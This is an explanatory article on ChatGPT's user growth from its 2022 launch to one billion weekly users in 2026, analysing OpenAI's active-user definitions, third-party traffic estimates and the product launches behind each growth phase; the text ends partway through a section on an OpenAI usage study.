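# ChatGPT's user growth, from its launch in 2022 to one billion users in 2026

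## What does OpenAI count as an active user of ChatGPT?

ChatGPT is a chatbot that answers typed or spoken requests using a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous quantities of text. Its maker, OpenAI, began in San Francisco in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk among its founders, according to the University of Georgia's *OpenAI makes move to go public one week after rival Anthropic*. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and in September 2026 it put the number of weekly users at 1.2 billion. The meaning of that number depends on which people OpenAI counts and which product they have to use to be counted.

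Anyone can use ChatGPT for free, even without signing in. People who sign in get the Free plan unless they pay for another individual plan: Go, Plus or Pro. In October 2026 these cost $8, $20 and at least $100 a month, according to IntuitionLabs' *ChatGPT Plans 2026*. On OpenAI's *Pricing* page in mid-2026, Free and Go had the same model, GPT-5.5 Instant, but Go allowed more messages, uploads and images. Plus added GPT-5.5 Thinking, a model for harder reasoning. Free and Go may show advertisements, but the more expensive plans do not, under the policy in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go*. Organisations have separate plans, which OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) lists as Business, Enterprise and Edu.

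OpenAI counts users of both personal and organisational plans. The 700 million weekly users it reported in August 2025 included those on Enterprise, Edu and Team (since renamed Business) as well as individual plans, according to Newsio's *OpenAI's ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025). OpenAI's *1 million business customers* (2025), from that November, reported a little over 7 million seats on organisational plans (one seat is a licence for one employee), equal to under 1% of the more than 800 million weekly users it also reported.

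ChatGPT users have become hard to distinguish from users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, because even ChatGPT's Free plan included some Codex access by mid-2026. Codex writes and changes software on a user's instructions. ChatGPT Work, an agent for long business tasks, followed in July 2026. It runs on Codex, and OpenAI is merging the separate Codex app into ChatGPT's desktop app, according to maxrave.dev's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, a new agent for long-running business tasks*. ChatGPT Work is different from "ChatGPT for Work", which was OpenAI's label in 2025 for the seats it sold to organisations.

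Use of the API, or application programming interface, is easier to separate from use of ChatGPT. Other firms pay for the API so that their software can send requests to OpenAI's models. The software company Intercom built its customer service agent, Fin, on those models. Someone who asks Fin about a late parcel is using OpenAI's technology but may never have opened ChatGPT.

### Daily, weekly and monthly counts

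A count of active users includes only people who used the product within a set period, which is one day for daily active users, seven days for weekly active users, and a month for monthly active users. Each user counts once per period, however many times they return. The total number of registered accounts is a poor measure of current use because it also includes people who tried ChatGPT briefly and never came back.

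A person can be an active user of ChatGPT without having an account. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and universities, counted signed-in users by login and everyone else by browser cookie, a small file that a website stores on a visitor's device. This method can count one person more than once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) describes the method and says it is unclear when OpenAI began to include logged-out users in its public totals.

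The choice of period matters a good deal, as a small example shows. Take ten people. Three use a product every day, four use it once a week and three use it once a month. On any given day a once-a-week visitor has a one-in-seven chance of turning up, and a once-a-month visitor has a chance of one in thirty. Adding up the chances gives the average count for each period, in a month of 30 days:

| Habit | People | Average day | Average week | Month |
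|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Once a week | 4 | 0.57 | 4.0 | 4 |
| Once a month | 3 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | about 3.7 | 7.7 | 10 |

The same ten people can be counted as 3.7, 7.7 or 10 users, and all three figures are correct. A monthly count can never be smaller than a weekly count made by the same method within that month, because everyone active in the week was also active in the month.

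The gap between weekly and monthly user counts depends on how often people use ChatGPT. Suppose that, of ten users, one came every day, two came once a week and seven came once a month. The month would have 10 users, but the average week would have 4.6. A weekly figure therefore can't be converted into a monthly one without data on how often people return.

### Why OpenAI's weekly figure is awkward to compare

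Most large consumer technology companies that publish user numbers give monthly figures, but OpenAI usually gives weekly ones. Mobile Dev Memo's *The WAU effect* (WAU stands for weekly active users) names only one other product of ChatGPT's size with a weekly figure, Apple's iPhone App Store. A June 2025 paper written for Apple put the store's weekly visitors at 813 million. Comparing ChatGPT's weekly total with another company's monthly total therefore understates ChatGPT's relative size by an unknown amount.

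Mobile Dev Memo offers some unflattering reasons why OpenAI might report weekly users, even though the monthly count would be larger. One is that revenue per user is higher when calculated with weekly users. In the ten-person example, the difference is 30%. Another is that a monthly count might make investors wonder how many people were left to win over. If many people use ChatGPT only some weeks, a weekly count near one billion could mean two billion monthly users or more.

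The essay's figure of two billion is a conjecture, because it relies on an inference, not a measurement, that people drift in and out of using ChatGPT. Its point about timing is better supported because it follows from the arithmetic. Suppose a new image tool brings the three once-a-month visitors back for a second visit two weeks later. The month still has 10 users, but the average week now has 8.4, a rise of 9% without any new users. Growth in a weekly count always combines new users with existing users who visit more often, and the two can't be separated using the total alone.

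Reporters also sometimes confuse weekly and monthly users. In February 2025, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, gave a figure of 400 million. PYMNTS's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap Says Company Reaches 400 Million Weekly Active Users* describes these as weekly users in the headline but monthly users in the text.

### What counts as activity in OpenAI Signals

OpenAI did not say what it counted as "active" in the posts where it reported its billion-user figures in the summer of 2026. A user could be counted as active for opening the app, signing in or sending a message, and each definition would give a different total.

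OpenAI has defined active users more exactly in OpenAI Signals, its published series of aggregated data on how people use individual ChatGPT plans. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) counts users as active if they sent a message in the seven days before the start of the month. It therefore measures weekly use once a month. Someone whose only message of the month is on the 10th is not counted, and the 1 January count covers the week after Christmas.

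The series leaves out users under 18, countries where ChatGPT does not operate, and everyone on an organisational plan. It therefore omits both schools' younger pupils and their Edu accounts. OpenAI acknowledges in *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) that the data understate use at work and in education because they exclude Codex and the enterprise and education products. The regional series also show growth relative to July 2023 rather than headcounts, so readers cannot add them up to check the 1.2 billion figure.

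Much of Signals describes messages rather than users. For the first version of the dataset, OpenAI classified 100,000 messages from each month between July 2024 and December 2025. All came from accounts with a declared age of 18 or over, which excludes people who had not signed in. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, extends the series to September 2026. In a sample of messages, a person who sends 100 counts 100 times as much as a person who sends one, so under-35s could send most of the messages without being most of the users.

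The Signals definition is the best guide to what OpenAI's researchers mean by an active user, but it does not necessarily apply to the headline totals, because those cover more plans and OpenAI may use a different threshold for them.

### ChatGPT, "our products" and "our models"

OpenAI has described the product being counted in different ways. In April 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, said that nearly a billion people a week used ChatGPT and Codex, according to Telecom Live's *Nearly a billion people now use ChatGPT and Codex weekly*. On 31 July, OpenAI wrote in *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that "our models" had reached more than one billion active users. A month later, it reported more than a billion weekly users for ChatGPT specifically in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). On 8 September, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gave the same round number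 for "our products" in *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026).

Read literally, these phrases describe groups of different sizes. A student with a free account is a user of ChatGPT. A programmer who works only in Codex is a user of OpenAI's products, but whether that person also counts as a user of ChatGPT depends on how OpenAI distinguishes the two products, and it has been removing that distinction. The customer with the late parcel doesn't use ChatGPT or any other OpenAI product, but has been reached by an OpenAI model.

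Counting users of all OpenAI's products instead of ChatGPT alone probably makes little difference. The investment research firm Sacra puts OpenAI's coding and work products at 20 million weekly users in mid-August 2026. Even if none of them used the ordinary chatbot, which is very unlikely, they would add about 2% to a billion.

Including people who use OpenAI's models through other companies' products could raise the total much more, and no public figure puts an upper limit on the increase. When someone asks Intercom's Fin a question, OpenAI bills Intercom and has no account for that person. It could hardly count such people the way it counts its own users, so the July total probably leaves them out. In CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, the news agency AFP also interprets the figure as covering all of OpenAI's own interfaces, mainly ChatGPT but also Codex.

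OpenAI counts business customers separately. In November 2025 it defined them as organisations that pay it for business use, through seats or through the developer platform. A firm counts as one customer whether it has five seats or fifty thousand. The employees who use those seats count individually towards the weekly user total, so it would make no sense to add the two figures together.

### Estimates from outside the company

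Research firms cannot see OpenAI's logs, so they publish panel estimates, which take the use observed in a sample of devices or web traffic and scale it up to the whole population. The accuracy of these estimates depends on how closely the sample matches the population, and they miss any use the firms cannot observe.

The best-known estimate of ChatGPT's monthly users comes from the market intelligence firm Sensor Tower. Gulf News' *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time* reports the firm's estimate that the app reached one billion monthly users in May 2026. OpenAI's last weekly figure before that was 900 million, from late February. Comparing the two figures suggests a much smaller gap between weekly and monthly use than the doubling Mobile Dev Memo had in mind. The comparison is inconclusive, however, because Sensor Tower's estimate excludes people who use ChatGPT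 only in a web browser.

Panel data can separate growth in the number of users from heavier use by each user, which a company's headline total cannot. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) uses browsing records from a panel of households, in which ChatGPT sessions per active household tripled between October 2024 and July 2025. The study attributes 65.5% of the increase to more households using ChatGPT, 14.9% to more sessions in each household that used it, and the rest to the two changes combined. Those shares imply that the proportion of households using ChatGPT grew about 2.3-fold, while sessions per household that used it grew about 1.3-fold.

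## How did ChatGPT grow from its launch to 300 million weekly users at the end of 2024?

ChatGPT gained users very quickly in its first months, more slowly until the spring of 2024, and then quickly again. OpenAI released user figures only occasionally. Others came from the Swiss bank UBS, and from insiders and documents cited by *The New York Times*, and the figures don't all measure the same thing.

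| Date stated | Figure | What it counted | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 1 million | People who had signed up | OpenAI |
| 1 February 2023 | 100 million | Estimated monthly users in January | UBS |
| 3 February 2023 | More than 30 million | Users, over an unstated period | Two unnamed insiders |
| 6 November 2023 | About 100 million | Weekly users | OpenAI |
| 29 August 2024 | More than 200 million | Weekly users | OpenAI |
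| September 2024 | About 350 million | Monthly users of OpenAI's services in June | Internal documents |
| October 2024 | More than 250 million | Weekly users | OpenAI |
| 4 December 2024 | 300 million | Weekly users | OpenAI |

### The launch and the first million

OpenAI released ChatGPT in a hurry. Kevin Roose interviewed current and former employees for a *New York Times* column, which Picciano (2023) reproduces in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* Roose reported that in mid-November 2022, executives told staff to release a free chatbot within two weeks. A stronger model, GPT-4, was nearly ready, but some executives feared that rivals would release their own chatbots first. They also thought feedback on an older model would help them improve the new one. ChatGPT therefore ran on an updated version of GPT-3, a model from 2020. OpenAI (2022) called the release a research preview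 and said it wanted to learn about the chatbot's strengths and weaknesses.

Some OpenAI staff bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an account that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quotes. OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had reached a million users within five days of its launch.

The only evidence for the one million figure is OpenAI's own statement. *How popular is ChatGPT?* (Korzekwa, 2023) traced it to a single tweet by Sam Altman. Korzekwa saw no strong reason to doubt the claim, but noted that it was imprecise and that Altman had a product to promote. Roose describes the million as people who had signed up, so the figure doesn't show how many came back. Days later, Greg Brockman tweeted that ChatGPT had two million users, and Altman asked him to delete the tweet because he thought it was unwise to advertise such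 rapid growth.

Traffic estimates from the web analytics firm Similarweb also show a very fast start. The firm's *ChatGPT's First Birthday is November 30* (2023) gives 153,000 visits on the first day, 15.5 million by the end of the first week and 58 million in the second week. The first-week figure looks high next to OpenAI's own figures. Even two million users would have had to visit almost eight times each to reach it, unless many people visited without signing up.

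ChatGPT often went down because OpenAI didn't have enough processing power to serve everyone who signed up. In February 2023 OpenAI announced ChatGPT Plus, a $20 monthly subscription with faster and more reliable access, and in March it gave subscribers GPT-4. Free users stayed on the older model for more than a year.

### Where "100 million users in two months" came from

The most quoted number in ChatGPT's history is an estimate by UBS analysts that it had 100 million monthly active users in January 2023. UBS published the estimate in a note on 1 February, and a Reuters report, carried by Inquirer Business as *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023), spread it. UBS cited Similarweb data showing an average of about 13 million unique visitors a day in January, more than twice the December level. UBS put the monthly total for December at 57 million, according to ITIF's *OpenAI's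 ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023).

Converting 13 million visitors a day into 100 million a month requires an assumption about how often people return. Over 31 days, 13 million visitors a day adds up to about 400 million visits, counting each person once per day. That is 100 million people if each came on four days in the month, 50 million if each came on eight, and 200 million if each came on two. In March 2023, Korzekwa looked for a detailed report behind the claim and did not find one.

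A website visitor is also not quite the same as a user, since some visitors open a page, look at it and leave. A news article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society makes the related objection that the 100 million figure was based on website visits, whereas the TikTok and Instagram totals that UBS compared it with were official counts of monthly users.

In the same week, two people with knowledge of the figures told Roose that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, considered their user count much more reliable than the 100 million figure, because Similarweb estimates traffic using information from some browser extensions.

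Similarweb's *ChatGPT Topped 1 Billion Visits in February* puts January's visits at 616 million, or about 20 million a day, four times what the insiders reported. Visits per user are similar, at roughly six a month using the UBS estimate and five using the insiders' numbers, so the two sets of figures differ almost entirely in scale. One possible reason is that people who install browser extensions were also more likely than others to try a new chatbot, which would inflate any estimate that relied on them. The insiders' numbers may also have been a few weeks old, but that could explain only part of the gap, because Similarweb's average for December was already 8.6 million visits a day.

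The true monthly total for January 2023 could therefore have been well below 100 million. UBS was more careful than much of the coverage that followed. Its analyst Lloyd Walmsley warned that there might be "an element of people just coming to look", according to Engadget's *ChatGPT reportedly reached 100 million users in January*. The analysts said only that they could not recall a consumer internet app growing faster. Korzekwa thinks reports of an outright record misreported remarks like this, and found that the mobile game Pokémon GO had grown faster.

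Nine months later, on 6 November 2023, Altman announced OpenAI's own figure of 100 million weekly users at the company's first developer conference. He said that ChatGPT had reached that number entirely by word of mouth. UBS's 100 million counted monthly users, so the matching figures don't mean that growth had stopped. The monthly total in November must have been at least 100 million and was probably much higher. Similarweb's estimate of 140.7 million unique visitors to the website in October is consistent with that.

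### The fall in web traffic in mid-2023

Visits to ChatGPT's website reached 1.8 billion in May 2023, then fell in June for the first time. Fortune (2023) reported Similarweb's preliminary estimates that June visits fell by 9.7% worldwide and 10.3% in the United States, and that unique visitors fell by 5.7%. Visits dropped further, to 1.4 billion in August, before recovering to 1.5 billion in September and 1.7 billion in October.

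Similarweb's counts of visitors give a different impression from its counts of visits:

| Month in 2023 | Visits | Unique visitors | Visits per visitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 1.0 billion | 153 million | 6.5 |
| May | 1.8 billion | 153.7 million | 11.7 |
| October | 1.7 billion | 140.7 million | 12.1 |

By these estimates, the website had no more visitors in May than in February, and visits rose by 80% because the average visitor came back more often. Similarly, visits recovered almost to their peak in the autumn, while the number of visitors stayed 9% below its peak. Similarweb published the February figure months before the other two and may have changed how it counted visitors in between. However, its estimate of January's visits barely changed over the same months, from 616 million to 617 million.

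A popular explanation for the summer drop in traffic was that American pupils had stopped using ChatGPT for homework. The timing fits, since traffic began to recover in September, when schools were back. By October, US visits were within 2% of their peak and worldwide visits were within 6%. But OpenAI also added speech and image features to ChatGPT that autumn, and one year of data isn't enough to separate their effect from that of the school calendar.

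Fortune suggested instead that people were getting a little tired of chatbots. That alone would not explain why visits recovered, but both explanations could be true. Students returning to school would push visits up, while people who had tried ChatGPT once out of curiosity would stay away, which could explain why the number of visitors did not recover.

Some users had also moved to a phone app, which the website figures don't include. OpenAI released one for iPhones in May 2023 and one for Android in July. Similarweb estimated that the two apps together had 5.2 million monthly users in the United States in September and 4.9 million in October. The website lost 13 million visitors worldwide between May and October, so the apps could account for a meaningful part of the loss. How much they account for depends on how many people used them in other countries and how many app users also kept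 visiting the website.

### The slow stretch and the second 100 million

OpenAI took almost ten months to go from 100 million to 200 million weekly users, and much of the increase probably came near the end. Big Technology's *Boom Times For ChatGPT* says Similarweb's data showed that usage stagnated for months in early 2024, then rose sharply.

On 29 August 2024, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had more than 200 million weekly users. Axios reported the figure first, and OpenAI spokesperson Taya Christianson then confirmed it to The Verge, according to *OpenAI says ChatGPT usage has doubled since last year* (Willison, 2024). Christianson also said that use of the API had doubled since the release of a cheaper model, GPT-4o mini, in July. An OpenAI manager explained that this referred to the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, so it does not measure growth in users.

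Internal documents suggest a much more sudden rise in the spring. About 350 million people a month used OpenAI's services as of June 2024, up from around 100 million in March, according to the *New York Times* report that Willison (2024) quotes. The June figure is consistent with 200 million weekly users in August.

The March figure is harder to explain, because OpenAI had reported about 100 million weekly users the previous November, and a monthly count by the same method should have been higher. Either use had fallen over the winter or the two counts used different methods.

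On 1 April 2024 OpenAI began letting people use ChatGPT without signing in, which might account for part of the jump. If the June count included these logged-out users, it would have added people without accounts and could have counted some people twice. The rise from 100 million to 350 million therefore does not necessarily mean that 250 million new people started using ChatGPT.

### 250 million in October and 300 million in December

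Both of the later figures come directly from OpenAI. When it announced $6.6 billion of new funding in early October, it said that more than 250 million people used ChatGPT every week, as Engadget's *ChatGPT added 50 million weekly users in just two months* reports. Sarah Friar repeated 250 million on Bloomberg TV on 28 October. On 4 December, Altman said that ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users, and OpenAI posted the same number on X later that day. In the post, which PYMNTS (2024) reproduces, OpenAI also said that users sent a billion messages a day. That is about 23 messages a week for each weekly user.

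Taken at face value, OpenAI's figures imply that weekly users grew by about 7% a month between November 2023 and August 2024, and by about 14% a month from then until December. The figures are less informative over shorter intervals, because "more than 200 million" and "more than 250 million" are thresholds that ChatGPT might have passed some time before OpenAI mentioned them. Friar was still using the second one almost four weeks after its announcement. The apparent slowdown in the autumn, when ChatGPT seems to have added 50 million users in the five weeks to early October and another 50 million in the next nine weeks, may therefore not be real.

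Outside data also show growth but don't confirm these totals. *ChatGPT doubled its weekly active users in under 6 months* (2025) summarises a report by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which analysed Similarweb's estimates. The firm found that usage rose in April and May 2024, in July and August, and again in September and October. Mobile app users increased by 5% to 15% every month over the year before the report came out in March 2025. Even at 5% a month, the app's audience would have grown by about 80% in a year.

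### What the product changes can explain

Andreessen Horowitz matched each of the three rises in 2024 to a product release: GPT-4o in the spring, Advanced Voice Mode in the summer and the o1 models in the autumn. It based this only on dates. A proper test of whether the releases caused the rises would compare people who had a new feature with similar people who did not have it yet.

GPT-4o is the most plausible of the three explanations. OpenAI released it on 13 May and gave free users limited access. They had been using GPT-3.5, so a very large group got a much better product at once. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI says more than 200 million people use ChatGPT every week* also notes that the doubling came after OpenAI had opened more features to free users. However, OpenAI had stopped requiring users to sign in only six weeks before GPT-4o's release, and monthly or quarterly figures can't separate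 the effects of the two changes.

Advanced Voice Mode and o1 are much weaker explanations, because OpenAI at first offered both only to paying customers. According to the internal documents, roughly 10 million people paid for ChatGPT in 2024, so features limited to them could not directly have added 50 million weekly users in the autumn, although publicity about those features might have attracted others. The start of the school year is at least as good an explanation. Engadget joked about pupils returning when it reported the 250 million figure, and traffic had also picked up in September the year before.

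The evidence for the phone apps is more direct, since analysts estimated how many people used them. Their estimates show that the apps became an important way to reach ChatGPT, but don't separate users who were new to ChatGPT from those who would otherwise have used the website.

Web search, which lets ChatGPT look up current information, came too late to explain much of the growth to 300 million. OpenAI launched it for paying customers on 31 October 2024 and opened it to free users with accounts on 16 December, twelve days after announcing that ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users.

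## What took ChatGPT from 300 million to 800 million weekly users in 2025?

ChatGPT gained half a billion weekly users in the ten months after December 2024. OpenAI's totals fit a fairly steady gain of about 11 million users a week over that period. A new image generator produced a sharp jump in late March and early April, but no single launch accounts for the whole increase.

### OpenAI's four figures

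| Date in 2025 | Weekly users | Who gave the figure | Average gain per week since the last figure | Growth per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February | 400 million | Brad Lightcap | 9 million | 12% |
| 31 March | 500 million | OpenAI | 18 million | 19% |
| 4 August | 700 million | Nick Turley | 11 million | 8% |
| 6 October | More than 800 million | Sam Altman | 11 million | 7% |

Lightcap gave the first figure to CNBC, whose report appears in Newsio's *OpenAI tops 400 million users despite DeepSeek’s emergence* (2025). He put the growth down to word of mouth and to people gradually finding uses for ChatGPT. ChatGPT kept growing even after DeepSeek, a Chinese rival, released its chatbot in January. Within ten days, DeepSeek's chatbot was the second most visited AI product in the world, according to a16z's *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps*.

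The second figure comes from OpenAI's *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025), which announced a $40 billion investment. The third comes from a post by Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who wrote that ChatGPT was "on track" to reach 700 million that week (quoted in Willison, 2025). Altman announced the fourth at DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025).

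The timing of OpenAI's announcements may explain why growth appears much faster in February and March than at any other time. Lightcap wrote on X that ChatGPT had "recently crossed" 400 million, according to TipRanks. If it did so in the first days of February, ChatGPT gained around 12 million users a week both before and after that date.

Turley also said that the total had quadrupled in a year. CNBC, quoted in Slashdot's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users, Up 4x From Last Year*, added that the total had grown 2.5-fold in the year to August 2024, and concluded that growth was accelerating. These ratios imply about 175 million weekly users in August 2024 and 70 million in August 2023, which fits the totals OpenAI published at the time. But annual ratios are a poor measure of growth in the latest few months. Monthly growth was already slowing by August, and by October the annual increase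 had fallen to about 3.2-fold.

### The image generator

OpenAI released the image generator, part of its GPT-4o model, on 25 March 2025. People used it to redraw their photographs in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company that made *Spirited Away*, and posted the results on social media. *Building, launching, and scaling ChatGPT Images* (Orosz, 2025), which draws on interviews with two of OpenAI's engineering leaders, reports that OpenAI had planned to open the tool to free users a few hours after paying subscribers. Demand from subscribers alone was so high that OpenAI waited until 27 March, and then let free users in gradually.

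Even so, databases could not keep up with the load, file storage hit its limits and the sign-up system nearly failed. Over a few nights, engineers rebuilt the image service so that free users' requests could wait in a queue until processors were available. Orosz reports that OpenAI avoided major outages. However, Engadget's *ChatGPT gained one million new users in an hour today* (2025) noted on 31 March that OpenAI had been reporting sign-up problems for more than a day, so some people probably couldn't join.

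That day, Altman announced that ChatGPT had added a million users in an hour. The engineers told Orosz that 100 million new users signed up in the first week. A few days later, Lightcap said that more than 130 million people had made over 700 million images, according to Business Standard's *'India is now our fastest-growing market', says OpenAI COO on ChatGPT boom*.

It is hard to tell from these numbers how many weekly users ChatGPT gained. A hundred million sign-ups in a week averages about 600,000 an hour, so Altman's record hour was less than twice the average. If every newcomer made an image, only about 30 million of the 400 million or more existing users tried the most popular feature OpenAI had launched in years. Probably many newcomers signed up but made no images. Some may have already used ChatGPT without an account, and if OpenAI was already counting them, their sign-ups did not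 add weekly users.

OpenAI published the 500 million figure four days after it began letting free users in, which was too early to include most of the surge. Sensor Tower estimated that the ChatGPT app's weekly users rose by 5% and its downloads by 11% in the launch week, according to OODA Loop. In the week beginning 31 March, weekly users rose by 27% and downloads by 216%, according to *MMM* (Pandey, 2025), a post on Sensor Tower's blog. The post also reports that the app passed 200 million weekly users for the first time during the launch. Together, the estimates imply that the app gained at least 40 million weekly users in the second week.

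If use of the website also grew by 5% in the launch week, the image generator contributed perhaps 20 to 25 million of the 100 million users that ChatGPT gained between 20 February and 31 March. Most of that increase therefore had another cause and came before the Ghibli craze.

The generator had more influence on the next stretch of growth, from 500 million to 700 million weekly users. Beebom's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users, That’s 9% of World Population* attributes that rise largely to the generator, but this is the outlet's inference, and Turley did not say it in his post. If all use of ChatGPT, not just use of the app, had grown by 27% in the week of 31 March, the total would have jumped by 135 million to 635 million. Only 65 million more users would then have arrived in the following 17 weeks, or fewer than 4 million a week, before growth returned to 11 million a week in August.

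Such a long lull is possible, but other explanations are more likely. Website use may have grown less than app use. Earlier in the year, Sensor Tower estimated that only 175 million of ChatGPT's 400 million weekly users used the app. Some newcomers may also have lost interest once the trend passed. Others stayed for a while, since Orosz lists newcomers "hanging around" among the causes of unexpected load. The generator could plausibly account for between a quarter and two-thirds of the 200 million, and the public data don't allow a narrower range.

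Outside estimates are more useful for the timing of the surge than for its size. Reuters' *Ghibli effect* (2025) cites Similarweb data showing that ChatGPT's average weekly users passed 150 million for the first time that year. OpenAI's total for the week when this happened was more than three times as high.

### Did the number of users double within weeks?

On 11 April 2025, Chris Anderson, the head of the conference organisation TED, interviewed Altman on stage. According to The Singju Post's transcript, Altman said that ChatGPT's last published figure was 500 million weekly users and that the number was growing very rapidly. Anderson recalled Altman telling him backstage that "we doubled in just a few weeks", and Altman replied that he had said that privately. Altman later said that something like 10% of the world used OpenAI's systems "a lot".

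Reporters combined the two remarks. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says ‘10% of the world now uses our systems a lot’*, took the doubling to refer to users and calculated a total of about 800 million, but noted that OpenAI had not yet responded to a request for confirmation. VentureBeat (2025) wrote that Altman had revealed 800 million weekly users, although he had not given that number on stage.

OpenAI's later figures rule out a doubling to 800 million weekly users within weeks that spring, unless ChatGPT had lost 100 million of them by August. Turley reported 700 million that month and described it as a rise from 500 million. The fastest doubling in OpenAI's published totals, from 200 million in August 2024 to 400 million in February 2025, took almost six months.

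The doubling Altman was talking about was most likely in computing power. In The Singju Post's transcript, Anderson's sentence ends "in terms of computer". An automatic transcript of TED's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Talks the Future of AI, Safety and Power* breaks off at "comput". The word was almost certainly "compute", the industry's term for processing power. Demand for compute could easily have doubled even if the number of users hadn't, because people had just made 700 million images in a week, and Altman said in the same interview that he was begging other companies for processors.

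Altman's remark about 10% of the world may have referred to a monthly or broader count, since he named no period and "our systems" covers more than ChatGPT. He may also have rounded up generously. The weekly total was probably well above 500 million by 11 April because of the image surge, and 600 million would have been about 7% of the world's population. OpenAI's executives have used the same percentage for different totals. Turley said "about 10%" in August 2025, when 700 million users were between 8% and 9% of the population, and again in March 2026, when 900 million were about 11%.

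### Search, memory and better free models

Turley has twice attributed ChatGPT's growth to gradual improvements. In August 2025, on Lenny's Podcast's *Nick Turley*, he credited roughly a third of the improvement in retention (how many people keep coming back) to better models, a third to new abilities such as web search and memory of past conversations, and a third to ordinary product work such as letting people use ChatGPT without logging in. In March 2026, on BG2Pod's *ChatGPT*, he gave the same split for the growth in users and called the removal of the login requirement one of the biggest moments. He did not mention the image generator in either answer.

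Retention has a large effect on the number of weekly users. Suppose ChatGPT has 500 million weekly users and 25 million new people arrive each week. If 4% of existing users leave each week, the total grows by 5 million. If 3% leave, it grows by 10 million, twice as much with the same number of new users.

Turley's equal thirds are clearly a rule of thumb, and he didn't tie them to a particular year. OpenAI removed the login requirement in April 2024, so much of the resulting growth probably came before 2025. Search is a more likely cause of the 2025 growth, because free users got it just as the climb from 300 million began, and it gave people a reason to open ChatGPT for everyday questions. According to Turley, use had once dropped at weekends and in the summer, when many people were away from work, but search and personalisation helped make ChatGPT part of people's private lives too. Some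 of the weekly users gained this way would have been people who already used ChatGPT occasionally.

Stronger free models explain less of the growth in 2025 than in 2024. GPT-4o had been available to free users since May 2024, and the day before GPT-5 came out, Turley said the average user had probably been on GPT-4o "for a while". OpenAI kept revising GPT-4o, and Turley thinks such small updates matter. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were a major technical advance of the period, but even in March 2026 he described reasoning in ChatGPT as relevant to only a very small group of people.

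### GPT-5

GPT-5 was the only major model change for free users in 2025. OpenAI released it on 7 August and gave everyone access, although Turley said many subscription companies would have kept such a model for paying customers. Sarah Friar predicted GPT-5 would bring in more users, according to a summary of her launch-day interview in TBPN Digest's *Sarah Friar* (2025).

GPT-5 was released three days after Turley's post about 700 million users, so it can't have contributed to that figure, except perhaps through advance publicity. ChatGPT then gained about 100 million users in nine weeks, or 11 million a week, the same average as in the 18 weeks before the release. The start of the school year probably helped too, since traffic had also risen in the autumns of 2023 and 2024. If GPT-5 attracted many new users, growth from other sources must have slowed by a similar amount. The totals are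 too rounded to show a small effect in either direction.

### Student offers, business seats and the Go plan

In April 2025 OpenAI made ChatGPT Plus free until the end of May for college students in the United States and Canada. There are a little over 20 million of these students. Even if all of them had been new to ChatGPT, they would have made up only about 4% of the 500 million weekly users it gained in 2025. Many were already using the free version, so the offer gave them a better plan without adding to the user count.

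Sales to organisations contributed even less. Lightcap reported more than 2 million business users in February, and OpenAI had sold about 7 million seats by November. Even if none of the roughly 5 million added users had used ChatGPT before, they would account for only about 1% of its growth over the year.

India was an important source of new users, but ChatGPT was growing there well before OpenAI offered a cheaper plan. The image generator spread quickly in India as soon as free users could try it, and the cricketer Sachin Tendulkar helped by sharing a Ghibli-style picture of himself. By early April, Lightcap was calling India ChatGPT's fastest-growing market.

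OpenAI introduced the Go plan in India on 19 August 2025 for 399 rupees a month, less than $5. ChatGPT had reached 700 million weekly users by then, so the plan could have influenced only the last 100 million. Its direct effect was probably small, because nobody needs a paid plan to count as an active user. Go could still have raised the weekly total by giving people who kept reaching the free plan's limits a cheap way to continue. OpenAI began offering Indian users a free year of Go on 4 November, four weeks after Altman announced 800 million weekly users, so that offer did not contribute to the total.

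## Who were the new users, and did they keep using it?

OpenAI's weekly user totals don't show who the new users were or whether the same people kept coming back. The most detailed evidence on both comes from *How People Use ChatGPT*, a September 2025 paper by Chatterji and colleagues, published through the US National Bureau of Economic Research, and from OpenAI Signals, which continues their work with newer data.

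### How the study worked

Six of the study's seven authors worked at OpenAI, some alongside university posts, and the seventh, David Deming, is an economist at Harvard. The OpenAI jobs gave the team access to logs that outside researchers don't have, which makes the results hard to check. Chatterji and colleagues offer their code on request, but it is of limited use without the logs.

The growth figures go back to ChatGPT's launch, but the findings on what people use it for come from a random sample of messages sent on the Free, Plus and Pro plans between May 2024 and June 2025. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a summary of the study, gives the sample size as 1.5 million conversations. The researchers picked conversations at random and then one message from each, so long conversations counted no more than short ones. According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, Signals samples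 messages directly, so a conversation of fifty messages has fifty times the weight of a conversation of one. Small differences between the 2025 study and later Signals data may therefore come from the different sampling methods.

A language model sorted the messages by topic and purpose, following instructions published in the study's appendix, and no researcher read them. To link messages to users' jobs and education, the team used a data clean room, a secure system that returns combined results without exposing individual records. It gave results only for groups of at least 100 people, according to the United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*.

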